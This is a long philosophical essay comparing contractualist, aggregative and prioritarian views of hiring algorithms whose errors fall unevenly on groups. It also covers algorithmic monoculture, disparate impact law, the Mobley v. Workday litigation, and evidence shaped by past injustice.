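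Philosophers call this adding up of different people's gains and losses *aggregation*, and many think it needs a limit. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, a worker named Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. His colleagues can save him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If the viewers' annoyance adds up, then with enough viewers it would outweigh Jones's pain. Most people think the colleagues should rescue him anyway, because no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football.

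### Comparing complaints one at a time

Scanlon's own theory, *contractualism*, rules out adding up the viewers' annoyance. It holds that an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives two rules for what is reasonable. People may object only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't pool their complaints. And nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Jones has by far the strongest complaint, so his colleagues must help him.

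Contractualists disagree about how to measure complaints when nobody knows who will lose. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, measures them ex ante, before the decision takes effect, and discounts each person's possible loss by how unlikely it is. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
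- The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- The third fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified by a genetic trait.

About 1,000 children die with either the second or the third vaccine. But the strongest complaint against the second concerns only a 0.1% risk, while 1,000 children can complain that the third leaves them to certain death. Frick therefore ranks the second vaccine first and the third last.

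His main argument starts by supposing that, for one child, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for her, so a guardian who cared only about her would choose it over the first. Every other child's guardian would do the same, so the doctors can tell each child that they did what was best for that child, given what they knew.

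An employer that replaces H with M1 can say the same to every applicant, because M1 lowers everyone's risk. M2 is more like the third vaccine. Compared with H, it raises the risk for each person in G by 40 percentage points and lowers it for each other applicant by 15.6. A person in G therefore has a complaint against M2 more than two and a half times as strong as another applicant's complaint against H, so an ex ante contractualist would keep H. The case against M2 is even stronger if M1 is also available, since M2 raises the risk for each person in G by 42 points compared with M1 and lowers it for each other applicant by only 4.7.

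The size of the group doesn't affect this comparison. If G had ten members instead of 1,000, the individual complaints would be the same, even though H would prevent only four wrongful rejections in G and cause about 1,558 outside it. Frick accepts that his theory goes too far in cases like this, and adds a second kind of moral reason, based on people's overall well-being, which can outweigh fairness to individuals. Stefánsson objects that Frick offers no principled way to weigh the two. An employer that follows Frick would know that fairness counts against M2, but not whether 1,004 fewer mistakes are enough to outweigh it.

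### Judging by how people end up

Other contractualists measure complaints ex post, by the harms people will foreseeably suffer. If doctors use the second vaccine, some children will almost certainly die, which is a far greater harm than losing a leg. An ex post contractualist therefore chooses the first vaccine, even though every child's guardian would have preferred the second.

Critics find this far too strict. Endörfer discusses air travel, in which planes occasionally drop debris on people below. If ten million people who never fly each have a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury, about ten will be hurt. No passenger would lose as much if flights stopped, so it seems that flights must stop. Endörfer defends the ex post form, but argues that it can permit more such activities if the victims receive compensation.

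The ex post form is surprisingly lenient in the applicant example. Some qualified people will be wrongly rejected whichever of the three arrangements the employer chooses, so the worst outcome is the same under all of them. Scanlon held that when the strongest complaints on each side are equal, the larger number should prevail. An ex post contractualist who accepts this tie-breaker will count wrongful rejections and prefer M2 to M1 because it wrongly rejects three fewer people. The theory is meant to protect individuals from the sum of other people's interests, but with this tie-breaker it gives people in G no protection.

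Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a version of contractualism that would restore some protection by counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they had to live with. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain about the risk. In the hiring case, a person in G whom M2 wrongly rejects could complain about both the rejection and the 60% risk. The strongest complaint would combine a rejection with a 20% risk under H and with an 18% risk under M1, so M1 would rank first and M2 last.

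*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) defends the ex post approach with a case about 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A bystander must choose whether a villain shoots at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose stronger glass stops bullets. The splinters from the stronger glass would permanently disfigure those 25 people and reduce each hostage's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist would spare her.

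Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage is equally likely to be in the weak one. A shot at the weak box gives each hostage an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. Shots at the other boxes give each about 9.52. The ex ante contractualist must therefore let the villain kill the person in the weak box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should matter, and thinks this sacrifices one person's life to spare many others a smaller harm, which contractualists had hoped to avoid. Frick can reply that the number of hostages matters only through its effect on each hostage's own prospects, an approach he calls "counting the numbers without aggregating".

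Rüger's case is a weaker objection to M1 than to a system that harms a few people badly for the sake of convenience. M1 wrongly rejects 999 people whose names the employer doesn't know, but H would wrongly reject about 2,000.

The ex post form also has trouble when outcomes are uncertain. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) describes several ways of exposing each of 40 million Californians to a one-in-40-million risk of death. One is a giant roulette wheel that will kill exactly one of them. Another is a gas that will almost certainly be harmless but has a one-in-40-million chance of killing them all. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Whoever ends up worst off under the wheel is certain to die, but even the worst-off person under the gas has only a one-in-40-million risk, so an ex post contractualist who discounts for improbability must treat the gas as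 almost harmless. The alternative is to add up 40 million tiny complaints, but then it is hard to explain why the football viewers' complaints don't add up too.

A hiring system could raise the same problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of rejecting all 10,000 applicants and a 90% chance of rejecting nobody. Its expected number of errors is about the same as M1's, but whoever ends up worst off has a complaint only a tenth as strong.

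Steuwer also shows that ex post verdicts can depend on who makes the decision. Suppose a chemical would save everyone in California from losing a little finger but would give each person an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. Across the state, the chance of at least one death is about 63%. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, it is just over 1%, which may be low enough for the county to go ahead. If every county did so, each person would face the same risk that the state was forbidden to impose. By similar reasoning, a risky test might be acceptable when many small employers each adopt it but not when a government adopts it for all of them.

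### Letting some complaints add up

Many philosophers want the number of people affected to matter, without letting viewers' enjoyment of football outweigh Jones's pain. *Partial aggregation* allows this. In Alex Voorhoeve's version, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and the claims that count are then added together. For example, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

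If we measure claims by changes in risk, the choice between H and M2 depends on how strong a claim must be, relative to a competing claim, to count. Each applicant outside G has a claim (15.6 points) 39% as strong as that of each person in G (40 points). If that is strong enough, M2 is the better choice, because the claims for it total 1,404 points against 400 for H. If it isn't, H is the better choice. The case for M2 over M1 is weaker, because each person outside G would gain 4.7 points, only 11% of the 42 that each person in G would lose.

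Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, thinks ex ante risk is the wrong way to decide which claims count. Suppose rescuers can save either Ted from certain death or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. On the usual ex ante measure, each New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk is too small for their claim to count, so the rescuers should save Ted. Francis thinks they clearly should save the 800.

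Francis also rejects the ex post form. Suppose 99 million people, including Bill, each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the draw will kill whoever holds the winning ticket. Stopping the draw would mean letting 99 million other people each break a finger. Since someone will almost certainly die, an ex post contractualist would stop the draw. But if Bill held the only ticket, it would be fine to let him face a one-in-100-million risk of death to prevent all the broken fingers. Bill's risk is the same in both cases, and Francis argues that other people's tickets can't make his claim stronger.

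Francis solves this by separating two things that philosophers usually treat as one. Whether a claim stays in the count depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened, but the expected loss determines how much the claim adds to the total and whether it can exclude other claims. The New Yorkers' claims stay in because they could die, but Bill's claim can't exclude claims about broken fingers because he probably won't die.

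In the applicant example, everyone could suffer the same harm, so no claim is excluded and the option with the larger total of claims wins. M2 therefore beats H by 1,404 to 400 and M1 by 423 to 420. Francis chose this version partly for simplicity and notes that others could give limited priority to people who face concentrated risk. Because M2's only advantage over M1 is making three fewer errors, even a very small priority would put M1 ahead.

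Many readers will dislike that the view would let rescuers spare everyone in a very large population a migraine rather than prevent the death of one randomly chosen Californian. Francis replies that people already accept such trade-offs. Making in-flight entertainment systems pollutes the air and may cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, by a rough estimate based on the systems' share of the world economy. Few people think airlines must therefore remove the screens, but many more would object if the same factories were sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

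### Giving low chances more weight

Stefánsson's view offers another compromise. It holds that raising a low chance of survival matters more than raising a high one, but it still adds up benefits across people. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney. The square root can represent the moral value of a patient's chance, because it rises steeply at first and then flattens. Giving the kidney to one patient yields √1 + √0 = 1, while tossing a coin yields √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. The coin toss is therefore better, although it saves no more lives.

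To apply this to the applicants, let *s* be a person's chance of a correct decision. It is 0.8 for everyone under H. Under M2, it is 0.4 in G and 0.956 outside it, so the square roots add up to

1,000 × √0.4 + 9,000 × √0.956 ≈ 632 + 8,800 = 9,432

The table compares this with two steeper curves, which Stefánsson doesn't discuss. A higher total is better, and totals are comparable only within a row.

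| Value of a chance *s* | Weight of a small gain at 40% compared with one at 80% | H | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √s | 1.4 times | 8,944 | 9,486 | 9,432 |
| −1/s | 4 times | −12,500 | −11,121 | −11,914 |
| −1/s² | 8 times | −15,625 | −12,379 | −16,098 |

M1 ranks first in every row. M2 ranks above H on the first two curves and below it on the third. Among curves of this type, H moves ahead of M2 when a small gain for someone with a 40% chance matters about seven times as much as the same gain for someone with an 80% chance. Someone who prefers H to M2 on these grounds must therefore give much more weight to the people worst served.

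It is doubtful that the account covers job applications. Stefánsson limits it to survival and harms that are similar enough, such as severe illness or paralysis, and allows that chances of income might add up. If chances of a job also add up, M2 is better than H. The account fits medical diagnosis better, at least where a missed diagnosis would be fatal. But Stefánsson suggests that an extra percentage point may become more valuable again close to certainty, so that going from 99% to 100% matters more than going from 59% to 60%. This could favor M2, which gives 9,000 people a 95.6% chance of a correct decision, depending on where the rise begins.

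### What is a person's risk under a fixed model?

All these calculations treat 60% as the risk that M2 imposes on a person in G. But M2's answer is fixed once she submits her file, so her risk depends on how we describe her.

| Description of the same person | Risk under M2 | Compared with H |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant | 10% | 10 points safer |
| An applicant in G | 60% | 40 points less safe |
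| An applicant whose file M2 rejects | 100% | 80 points less safe |

The choice of description can change whether a model is acceptable. Under the first description, M2 is in everyone's interest and an ex ante contractualist should accept it. Under the second, M1 is acceptable but M2 is not. Under the third, neither model is acceptable, because each person M1 rejects loses 80 points of safety compared with H, while each person it passes gains only 20.

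Stefánsson's sums also change if every applicant's chance under a model is either 0 or 1. The square roots then add up to 9,001 for M1 and 9,004 for M2. Both still beat H, at 8,944, but M1 no longer leads M2. The steeper curves become useless, because a single person with no chance makes the total infinitely bad. They would rank H higher even if a model failed only one person in a million, which conflicts with Stefánsson's requirement that enough other people can outweigh one person with no chance.

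Frick uses *epistemic* chances, which depend on the available evidence, so testing M2 on people with career gaps gives them a complaint by raising their risk from 10% to 60%. Rüger objects with a variation on the third vaccine. Doctors have tested all the children and know that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has erased the names. Each child's risk is now 0.1% on the available evidence, so Frick has to permit the vaccine. He would have to forbid it again if a technician recovered the file, even though recovering it would not change what the vaccine does to anyone.

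Frick does limit ignorance as an excuse. In a similar case where identifying the children would be very expensive, he argues that doctors can justify going ahead by pointing to reasonable limits on what they can spend. Employers will find this harder to argue, because running a model on a file costs almost nothing. But to learn which rejections are mistakes, a real employer would have to check who could do the job, which it might manage for a sample from each group but not for every applicant. The evidence we can reasonably expect it to have will often be a group's error rate, which is a practical reason to use the 60% figure.

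Steuwer prefers *objective* chances, which don't depend on what anybody knows. Contractualism asks whether an action is justifiable to each person, which already involves imagining complaints that nobody has made. Steuwer sees no reason to ignore a complaint just because the decision-maker can't name the person who has it. Suppose a doctor must give two unconscious patients the same treatment and knows that it will help the one with disease X and harm the one with disease Y, but not which patient has which. As far as the doctor knows, each has a 50% chance of benefiting, but it would be self-deception to conclude that their interests coincide. On this view, testing M2 reveals a complaint that people in G had all along.

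This seems the better view of what testing does, but it also gives M1's victims a complaint, since their results are just as settled. Steuwer distinguishes *doomed* victims, who never had a chance, from *luckless* ones, who had a real chance and lost. Steuwer retells a wartime story, which its original teller couldn't vouch for, about bomber crews on a Pacific island who had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. A rival plan would have sent half of them, chosen by lot, on one-way flights with extra bombs and kept the other half behind. It would have doubled the survival rate, but the air base rejected it. Both shared models resemble the rejected plan, because they leave fewer victims than H but give those victims no chance.

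The comparison doesn't by itself rule out M1. Steuwer also accepts that complaints can add up when they are close enough in strength. If the 20-point gain for each person M1 passes is close enough to the 80-point loss for each person it rejects, the gains outweigh the losses by about 1,800 to 799. The stakes also matter, since a wrongful rejection is much less serious than death.

Steuwer argues that human screeners can give people an objective chance even if the laws of physics determine everything the screeners do, because chances can be real at the level at which people make choices. Before someone tosses a coin, heads has a real chance of one half. Once the coin has landed under the person's hand, the result is settled, even though nobody knows it yet. A file that a screener hasn't opened yet is like the coin before the toss, while a file already submitted to a fixed model is like the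 covered coin. Stefánsson uses a related theory of chance, partly because it allows a chance to be good for people even if they lose.

Timing therefore matters, because when an employer adopts M2, next year's applicants haven't written their applications. They may still describe their experience differently or take another course, so some of their risk isn't settled. But their career gaps are already fixed, and if M2 rejects 60% of people with such gaps, each of them may face a real chance of rejection close to 60%. The group figure would then reflect more than the employer's ignorance of who will be rejected.

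Before the developer trains the model, it may be even less settled who will do badly under it, because training can involve randomness. The developer might therefore argue that everyone had an equal chance of doing well. Frick rejects similar arguments. A rule that picked a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments might be in everyone's interest beforehand, but following it would later mean experimenting on a particular unwilling person. He therefore requires each step to be justifiable to everyone when it is taken. A fair lottery during training would not excuse an employer for deploying a model that it now knows to be bad for G.

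Francis offers a rule for choosing between descriptions when the decision-maker and everyone affected have the same information. Under this rule, each person's claim should match that person's own assessment of the risk. If everybody knows how M2 treats career gaps, a woman with one will put her risk at 60%, and so should the employer. The rule doesn't cover cases where the employer has test results that the applicants haven't seen, which may be the usual situation.

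### Does M1 leave anyone with a complaint?

On the group figures, M1 gives everyone a lower risk of error than H does, but people in G still have twice the error rate of everyone else. If that gap is itself unfair, it could be closed by keeping H, which has the same error rate for everyone, or by making M1 reject 18% of everyone. Keeping H would cause 1,001 more wrongful rejections than M1, 20 of them in G. Raising M1's rate would harm 801 more people outside G and help nobody.

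Stefánsson raises this *levelling-down objection* against valuing equal chances for their own sake, and prefers to give extra weight to people with low chances, whatever chances others have. Some egalitarians reply that levelling down can be worse overall even though it is better in one respect, equality. On either view, the gap between the groups is a poor reason to go back to H.

People in G have a stronger complaint if the developer could have served them better. Suppose a third model, M3, would wrongly reject 12% of G and 10% of everyone else. It would make 1,020 mistakes, 21 more than M1. Choosing M1 over M3 raises the risk of a mistake by six percentage points for each person in G and lowers it by 0.9 points for each other applicant, so an ex ante contractualist would choose M3. But M1 still has the higher total on all three curves in the table, because even the steepest doesn't give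 G enough extra weight to make up for M3's additional mistakes. These theories therefore disagree about how much accuracy to give up for G, even when nobody proposes a return to H.

The earlier arrangement, with M2 for everyone outside G and human screeners for G, avoids most of this disagreement. Nobody is at greater risk than under H, and the total falls to 596. Compared with M1, the risk is two points higher for each person in G and 4.7 points lower for every other applicant, so the arrangement does better than M1 on the ex ante comparison as well as on the total and all three curves. An employer faces the hard choice between H and M2 only if it can't divide the files this way, perhaps because it doesn't know who belongs to G or no longer has any human screeners.

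## Is it a separate wrong to be failed everywhere, or as a member of a group?

If each applicant gets only one decision, everybody has a lower risk of rejection under M1 than under H. But if each applies to ten employers, switching from H to M1 raises everybody's risk of getting no offer at all, from almost nothing to 18% in G and 9.1% outside it. An ex ante contractualist will therefore choose M1 if they look at single rejections, but keep H if they look at whole job searches.

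M1 shuts out 999 people, and losing every chance of a job is a much bigger harm than losing one. Perhaps that harm is all there is to explain. But some critics think a person is also wronged when every employer makes the same mistake about her, or when employers make it mostly about people like her. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued for the first view in 2022.

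### One arbitrary rejection

Creel and Hellman begin by conceding that a decision doesn't wrong anyone merely by being arbitrary. Suppose a hiring manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. Rejected applicants would call this arbitrary, and Creel and Hellman agree. They reach their conclusion by considering what the applicants' complaint could mean.

Calling a decision arbitrary could mean that it was unpredictable. People who spent time applying because an advertisement listed other criteria may have a grievance, but it is about a broken promise. It could also mean that no rule governed the decision. That hardly fits an algorithm, which follows rules even when nobody can understand them. An explanation would still be useful to a rejected borrower, who might discover that her file lists a bankruptcy she never had, but it would help her correct the file whether or not the lender's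 rule made sense.

Or the complaint could be that the rule is unreasonable. If a lender had a duty to serve the public or the borrower, an unreasonable rule might breach it, but then the breach would be the wrong. Otherwise "unreasonable" has to mean that the rule serves the lender's own aims badly. A single mistake doesn't prove this, since every method makes some. The borrower would have to show that, on the evidence available, another method would have worked better overall. Even then, she would be saying that the lender owed it to her to pursue its own profits more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. (Rejecting someone for her race does wrong her, but not because it is arbitrary, since racial discrimination can sometimes serve an employer's aims.)

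They give a similar answer to people who appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. If the principle means applying one rule to everybody, an algorithm satisfies it. If it means treating people alike when they are alike in the ways that matter for the rule's purpose, a bad rule violates it. Suppose a short woman and a tall man are equally good at making widgets, and the algorithm picks only her. The algorithm is then worse at finding widget makers than it could be, but the complaint is again about inefficiency.

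On the first reading, the principle favours M1 over H, since only M1 is sure to give identical files the same answer. Anyone who objects to M1 must therefore object to something other than inconsistency.

### The same rejection from every employer

Creel and Hellman think the situation changes when a whole sector uses the same arbitrary rule. Models can learn such rules by accident. Suppose only a few people in the training data went to Williams College, and all of them happened to be bad employees. The model may then reject every Williams graduate. If only one firm uses the model, those graduates can apply elsewhere, but if every firm uses it, or buys from rival vendors that trained on the same data, they will be rejected everywhere.

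Creel and Hellman say that many moral theories would object to systemic exclusion, their term for shutting someone out of a large part of an important sector. How serious the exclusion is depends on how much of the sector is closed and how much the sector matters, so exclusion from work or credit is worse than exclusion from something trivial. A harm this serious needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one because it doesn't even help the employers who use it. Arbitrariness therefore matters only indirectly, because it removes a possible justification.

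Employers have a reason to use an accurate model, since it helps them find good staff. But Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough. An employer's interest in better hiring may justify turning someone away from one firm but not excluding her from a profession. They therefore want to break up repeated rejections, for instance by adding randomness, instead of looking for arbitrary features.

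M1 is the accurate kind of model, and another of their examples shows what its accuracy can justify. Ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model picks all of them except Juan, and another picks all of them except Alice. An employer has a good reason to use either model, but no reason to prefer the one that rejects Juan. Similarly, M1's accuracy may justify about 1,000 wrongful rejections at each employer, but it doesn't justify all ten employers rejecting the same people if equally accurate models would reject different ones.

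This is a strong argument because employers would give up little or no accuracy. But it depends on such alternatives being available. If all the accurate models on the market reject the same people, as competing systems often do, employers can get variety only by making more mistakes, and Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't establish how many more would be acceptable.

### What could make exclusion a wrong?

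Creel and Hellman deliberately leave open which moral theory explains the wrong. The simplest explanation is that a first opportunity is worth more than a second. A first job offer provides an income, while a tenth adds only a little choice. Suppose each further offer is worth half as much as the one before. The average applicant's offers are then worth as much as 1.99 first offers under H and 1.80 under M1, although M1 produces about nine offers per person and H only eight. The total value is higher under H unless each offer is worth at least 85% of the previous one.

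So even someone who only adds up benefits can object to M1. But this objection shows only that M1 does more harm than one would infer from the number of rejections, not that it wrongs people in an additional way. The objection also applies equally to a person whom M1 rejects ten times and to the very rare person under H whom ten separate screeners happen to misjudge.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a second explanation. She holds that equality is mainly about people's standing towards one another, so nobody should be at another's mercy or belong to a class that others look down on. M2 clearly threatens this kind of equality, because it would keep 600 of the 1,000 people with long career gaps out of work, and others might start to see a gap as proof that someone is unemployable. M1's victims are less likely to become a despised class, because 819 of the 999 have no such gap and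 may have nothing else in common. Many would still come to depend on relatives or benefits, and some would wrongly conclude that they were no good at their work. Anderson's theory therefore gives grounds for objecting to M1 too, but mainly where the exclusion lasts long enough to have these effects.

The third explanation concerns the routes people take to opportunities. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, including Creel, 2023) takes it from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. It describes an imaginary society in which warriors get the best food, housing and respect, and everyone takes a fighting test at sixteen that decides who becomes one. Warriors' children have an unfair advantage because they eat better and train at home. Even if the society sent all children to the same academy from birth, a gifted musician could still complain that there is only one way to succeed,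 and a promising fighter could complain that there is only one test, whose flaws might hide her talent.

Fishkin calls a decision point like this test a *bottleneck*. A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities and when it controls them more strictly, from a weak preference to an absolute bar. Its legitimacy depends on how well its use can be justified. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen CVs. That makes the service pervasive, but it is less strict where recruiters can overrule its scores. In the applicant example, M1 is as severe as possible because it controls all ten jobs and nobody can overrule it.

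Jain and colleagues argue that a bottleneck can be severe enough to justify acting on it even when it is legitimate. They also conclude that variety in who gets opportunities is valuable in itself, unlike variety in models, criteria, procedures or decision-makers. Ten employers with ten different models would be no improvement if the models all rejected the same people. They also imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. They count this as pluralism, because nobody stays excluded. M1 passes about 90% of applicants, so on this view most of what is wrong with it is that it excludes the same 10% every time.

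Fishkin's theory gives the best account of a separate wrong. It explains why M1's victims have a complaint that the unlucky person under H lacks, even though they all end up without a job. She had ten real chances and lost them all, while each of M1's victims had only one, because the same model decided all ten applications. The theory also applies to people with savings and to people who share no recognisable trait.

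### Objections

Some people deserve to be rejected everywhere. No hospital should hire a surgeon who can't operate safely, and it would be absurd to introduce hiring errors so that a few such surgeons get jobs. This objection doesn't apply to M1's 999 victims, who are all qualified by assumption, but it does apply to most of the real evidence, which rarely shows who could have done the job. It also limits Jain and colleagues' claim about severity. Being rejected everywhere may be a reason to offer the surgeon retraining or other kinds of work, but it isn't a reason to make tests of surgeons less reliable.

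A second objection is that human recruiters' errors can also be correlated, whereas Creel and Hellman contrast the shared model with a thousand human decision-makers who each have their own good, biased and arbitrary criteria. This doesn't refute the argument, but it means the wrong isn't specific to machines. A qualified person whom every human recruiter rejects for her accent has the same complaint. The main practical difference is that the shared model's owner could change it, while the recruiters would each have to change their minds.

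The argument is also weaker for government agencies. A benefits office was already the only place to claim before it used a model, so the model takes away no alternatives. And the concession about shoelaces covers only decisions without set criteria. The law defines who qualifies for a benefit, so even one wrongful refusal violates a claimant's rights. H makes about twice as many wrongful refusals as M1, which is a reason to use M1, at least if the office doesn't also use it to hear appeals or to judge the same person's later claims.

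### Disparate impact

None of this depends on who the victims are, but US discrimination law considers which groups are harmed. A practice that looks neutral has a *disparate impact* if it disproportionately harms a protected group, such as women or Black people, whether or not anyone intended it to. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the three traditional steps in such cases. The plaintiff first shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes that the central question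 is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

Career gaps are not a protected characteristic, but women may have more of them. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants are women, and women make up 800 of the 1,000 people in G. The table applies the regulators' four-fifths rule.

| Arrangement | Pass rate in G | Pass rate outside G | G's rate as a share of the others' | Women's rate as a share of men's |
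|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| M1 | 82% | 90.9% | 90% | 99% |
| M2 | 40% | 95.6% | 42% | 93% |

M2 rejects most people with career gaps but still passes the test when it is applied by sex, because most women have no gap. If the law protected people with gaps, M2 would fail badly, and those people could point to M1 as an almost equally accurate alternative. They would have a much weaker case against M1.

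The four-fifths rule compares groups' pass rates in one round of decisions, so it can't detect whether the same individuals are failing repeatedly. Its figures would be the same whether one employer used M2 or all ten did. A model could have identical pass rates for every protected group and still shut 1,000 people out of all ten employers.

The federal government is also retreating from disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional, Knappenberger reports. In its view, the law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. M2 would probably meet that standard easily, since it halves mistakes. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal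 to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the Civil Rights Act still contains disparate impact provisions, and private plaintiffs continue to bring cases.

### Mobley v. Workday

In one such case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023, a single vendor whose screening software many employers use. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and got none of them. In July 2024, a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The judge rejected the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers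 Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

The ruling on agency matters for Creel and Hellman's argument, which leaves it unclear who owes the justification. No single employer excludes an applicant from a whole sector, since each rejects her only once. If anybody is responsible for the combined effect, the vendor is an obvious candidate.

Workday replies that there is no combined effect. In May 2025, the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over sue together, because Mobley had alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score and screen people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability.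 According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the plaintiffs are challenging three features, which two companies built with different data and which each customer enables and configures for itself. Workday also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a challenged feature as from the 112 that had.

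So the dispute is partly about whether Workday's customers are more like ten employers sharing M1 or ten employers with separate screeners. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### When the evidence comes from an injustice

A disparate impact claim depends on whether a group does worse, not on how it came to do worse. Hellman has argued that the history matters too. As Jain and colleagues describe her view, a decision *compounds* an injustice if it treats a wrong someone has suffered, or its effects, as a reason to make her still worse off. One health-care algorithm used patients' past costs to predict how much care they would need. Because the US health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm underestimated their needs and denied them extra care. In the applicant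 example, M2 compounds an injustice if it rejects a woman for a career gap that began when an employer illegally fired her for being pregnant, but not if she took the time off to sail.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti argue in *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) that this idea condemns too much. They compare two systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts crime from past records, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to locate crimes as they happen. Suppose segregation and underinvestment have led to more crime in minority neighbourhoods. Both systems will send more patrols there and expose innocent residents to more mistaken stops. Both therefore compound the injustice, yet the cameras seem less unfair.

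Loi and colleagues explain the difference with a counterfactual test, which evidence passes if it would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice in question. To apply it, one identifies why the evidence predicts the outcome and checks whether that mechanism is part of an injustice. If it is, one imagines the mechanism gone and considers whether the prediction would still work. In a just society, a camera would still show who committed a crime, but past crime records would be much less useful for predicting where the next crime will happen, at least where segregation explains the pattern. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass the test, because crowds attract thieves in any society.

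The test gives subtler results in medicine. Suppose a scarce drug works less well in people with diabetes, and poor access to healthy food has made diabetes more common in one community. Diabetes passes the test as a reason to give the drug to someone else, because the drug would work less well in people with diabetes even in a just society. Unstable housing fails the test, because patients without a stable home do worse on the drug when they miss appointments or can't store it properly, and a fairer society would give them the help they need.

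Loi and colleagues argue that when evidence fails the test, we should be more cautious about using it to punish or restrict people, but they think the failure strengthens the case for using it to help them. A hospital that knows patients in unstable housing do worse should offer them transport and storage, not withhold the drug.

A career gap passes or fails depending on why it predicts poor work. If skills fade during any long absence, it passes. If returning mothers do worse only because employers give them bad shifts and no training, it probably fails, and the better response is to provide the training. The right explanation will often be hard to know. Loi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe a society without the injustice, but they think reasonable confidence is enough.

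Their test concerns informative evidence, but M2's errors raise a different problem. Everyone in G is qualified, so in the applicant example a gap doesn't indicate whether a person can do the job. M2 would be just as wrong about them if every gap had an innocent cause. A model can pass the counterfactual test and still have a much higher error rate for one group, so the test can't replace a comparison of error rates.

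### Groups without a history of disadvantage

Suppose M2 rejected 60% of Williams graduates instead of 60% of people with career gaps. If the graduates had suffered no earlier injustice, M2 couldn't compound one, and few people would worry about them becoming a new underclass. Yet each rejected graduate would lose the same job as a rejected applicant with a career gap.

Lazar and Stone, two philosophers whose work Loi and colleagues discuss, hold that the same difference in performance is worse when the group it harms already suffers more injustice. On their principle, a predictive model is unjust if someone could improve it for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. The earlier choice between M1 and M3, the model that serves G slightly better, shows that whether a loss seems disproportionate can depend on how we measure it. M3 looks like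 a good trade because it lowers the risk for each person in G by much more than it raises the risk for anyone else, but it looks worse when we count the people affected, since it spares 60 people in G and harms 81 others.

An employer that can't fix every error at once can reasonably give priority to those against a disadvantaged group. The group's members are more likely to be rejected elsewhere too, so a mistake usually harms them more. But that reason weakens as more firms reject the same people. A Williams graduate rejected by one firm has plenty of other options. If every firm rejects her, she has no more job offers than anyone else M2 excludes, though she may have richer parents. A history of disadvantage can make errors against a group worse, but the lack of one doesn't excuse them.

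Other groups have no name. Creel and Hellman give the joke example of a model that reacts to people who wear purple shoelaces, often scratch their right ear and have a square forehead. No law protects such people, and they would never find one another. Auditors may not find them either. Creel and Hellman cite a proof that checking every possible subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, and the practical method that accompanies it ignores groups below a certain size. Creel and Hellman are concerned about even one person whom every system misjudges, and they compare that person to the biblical Job.

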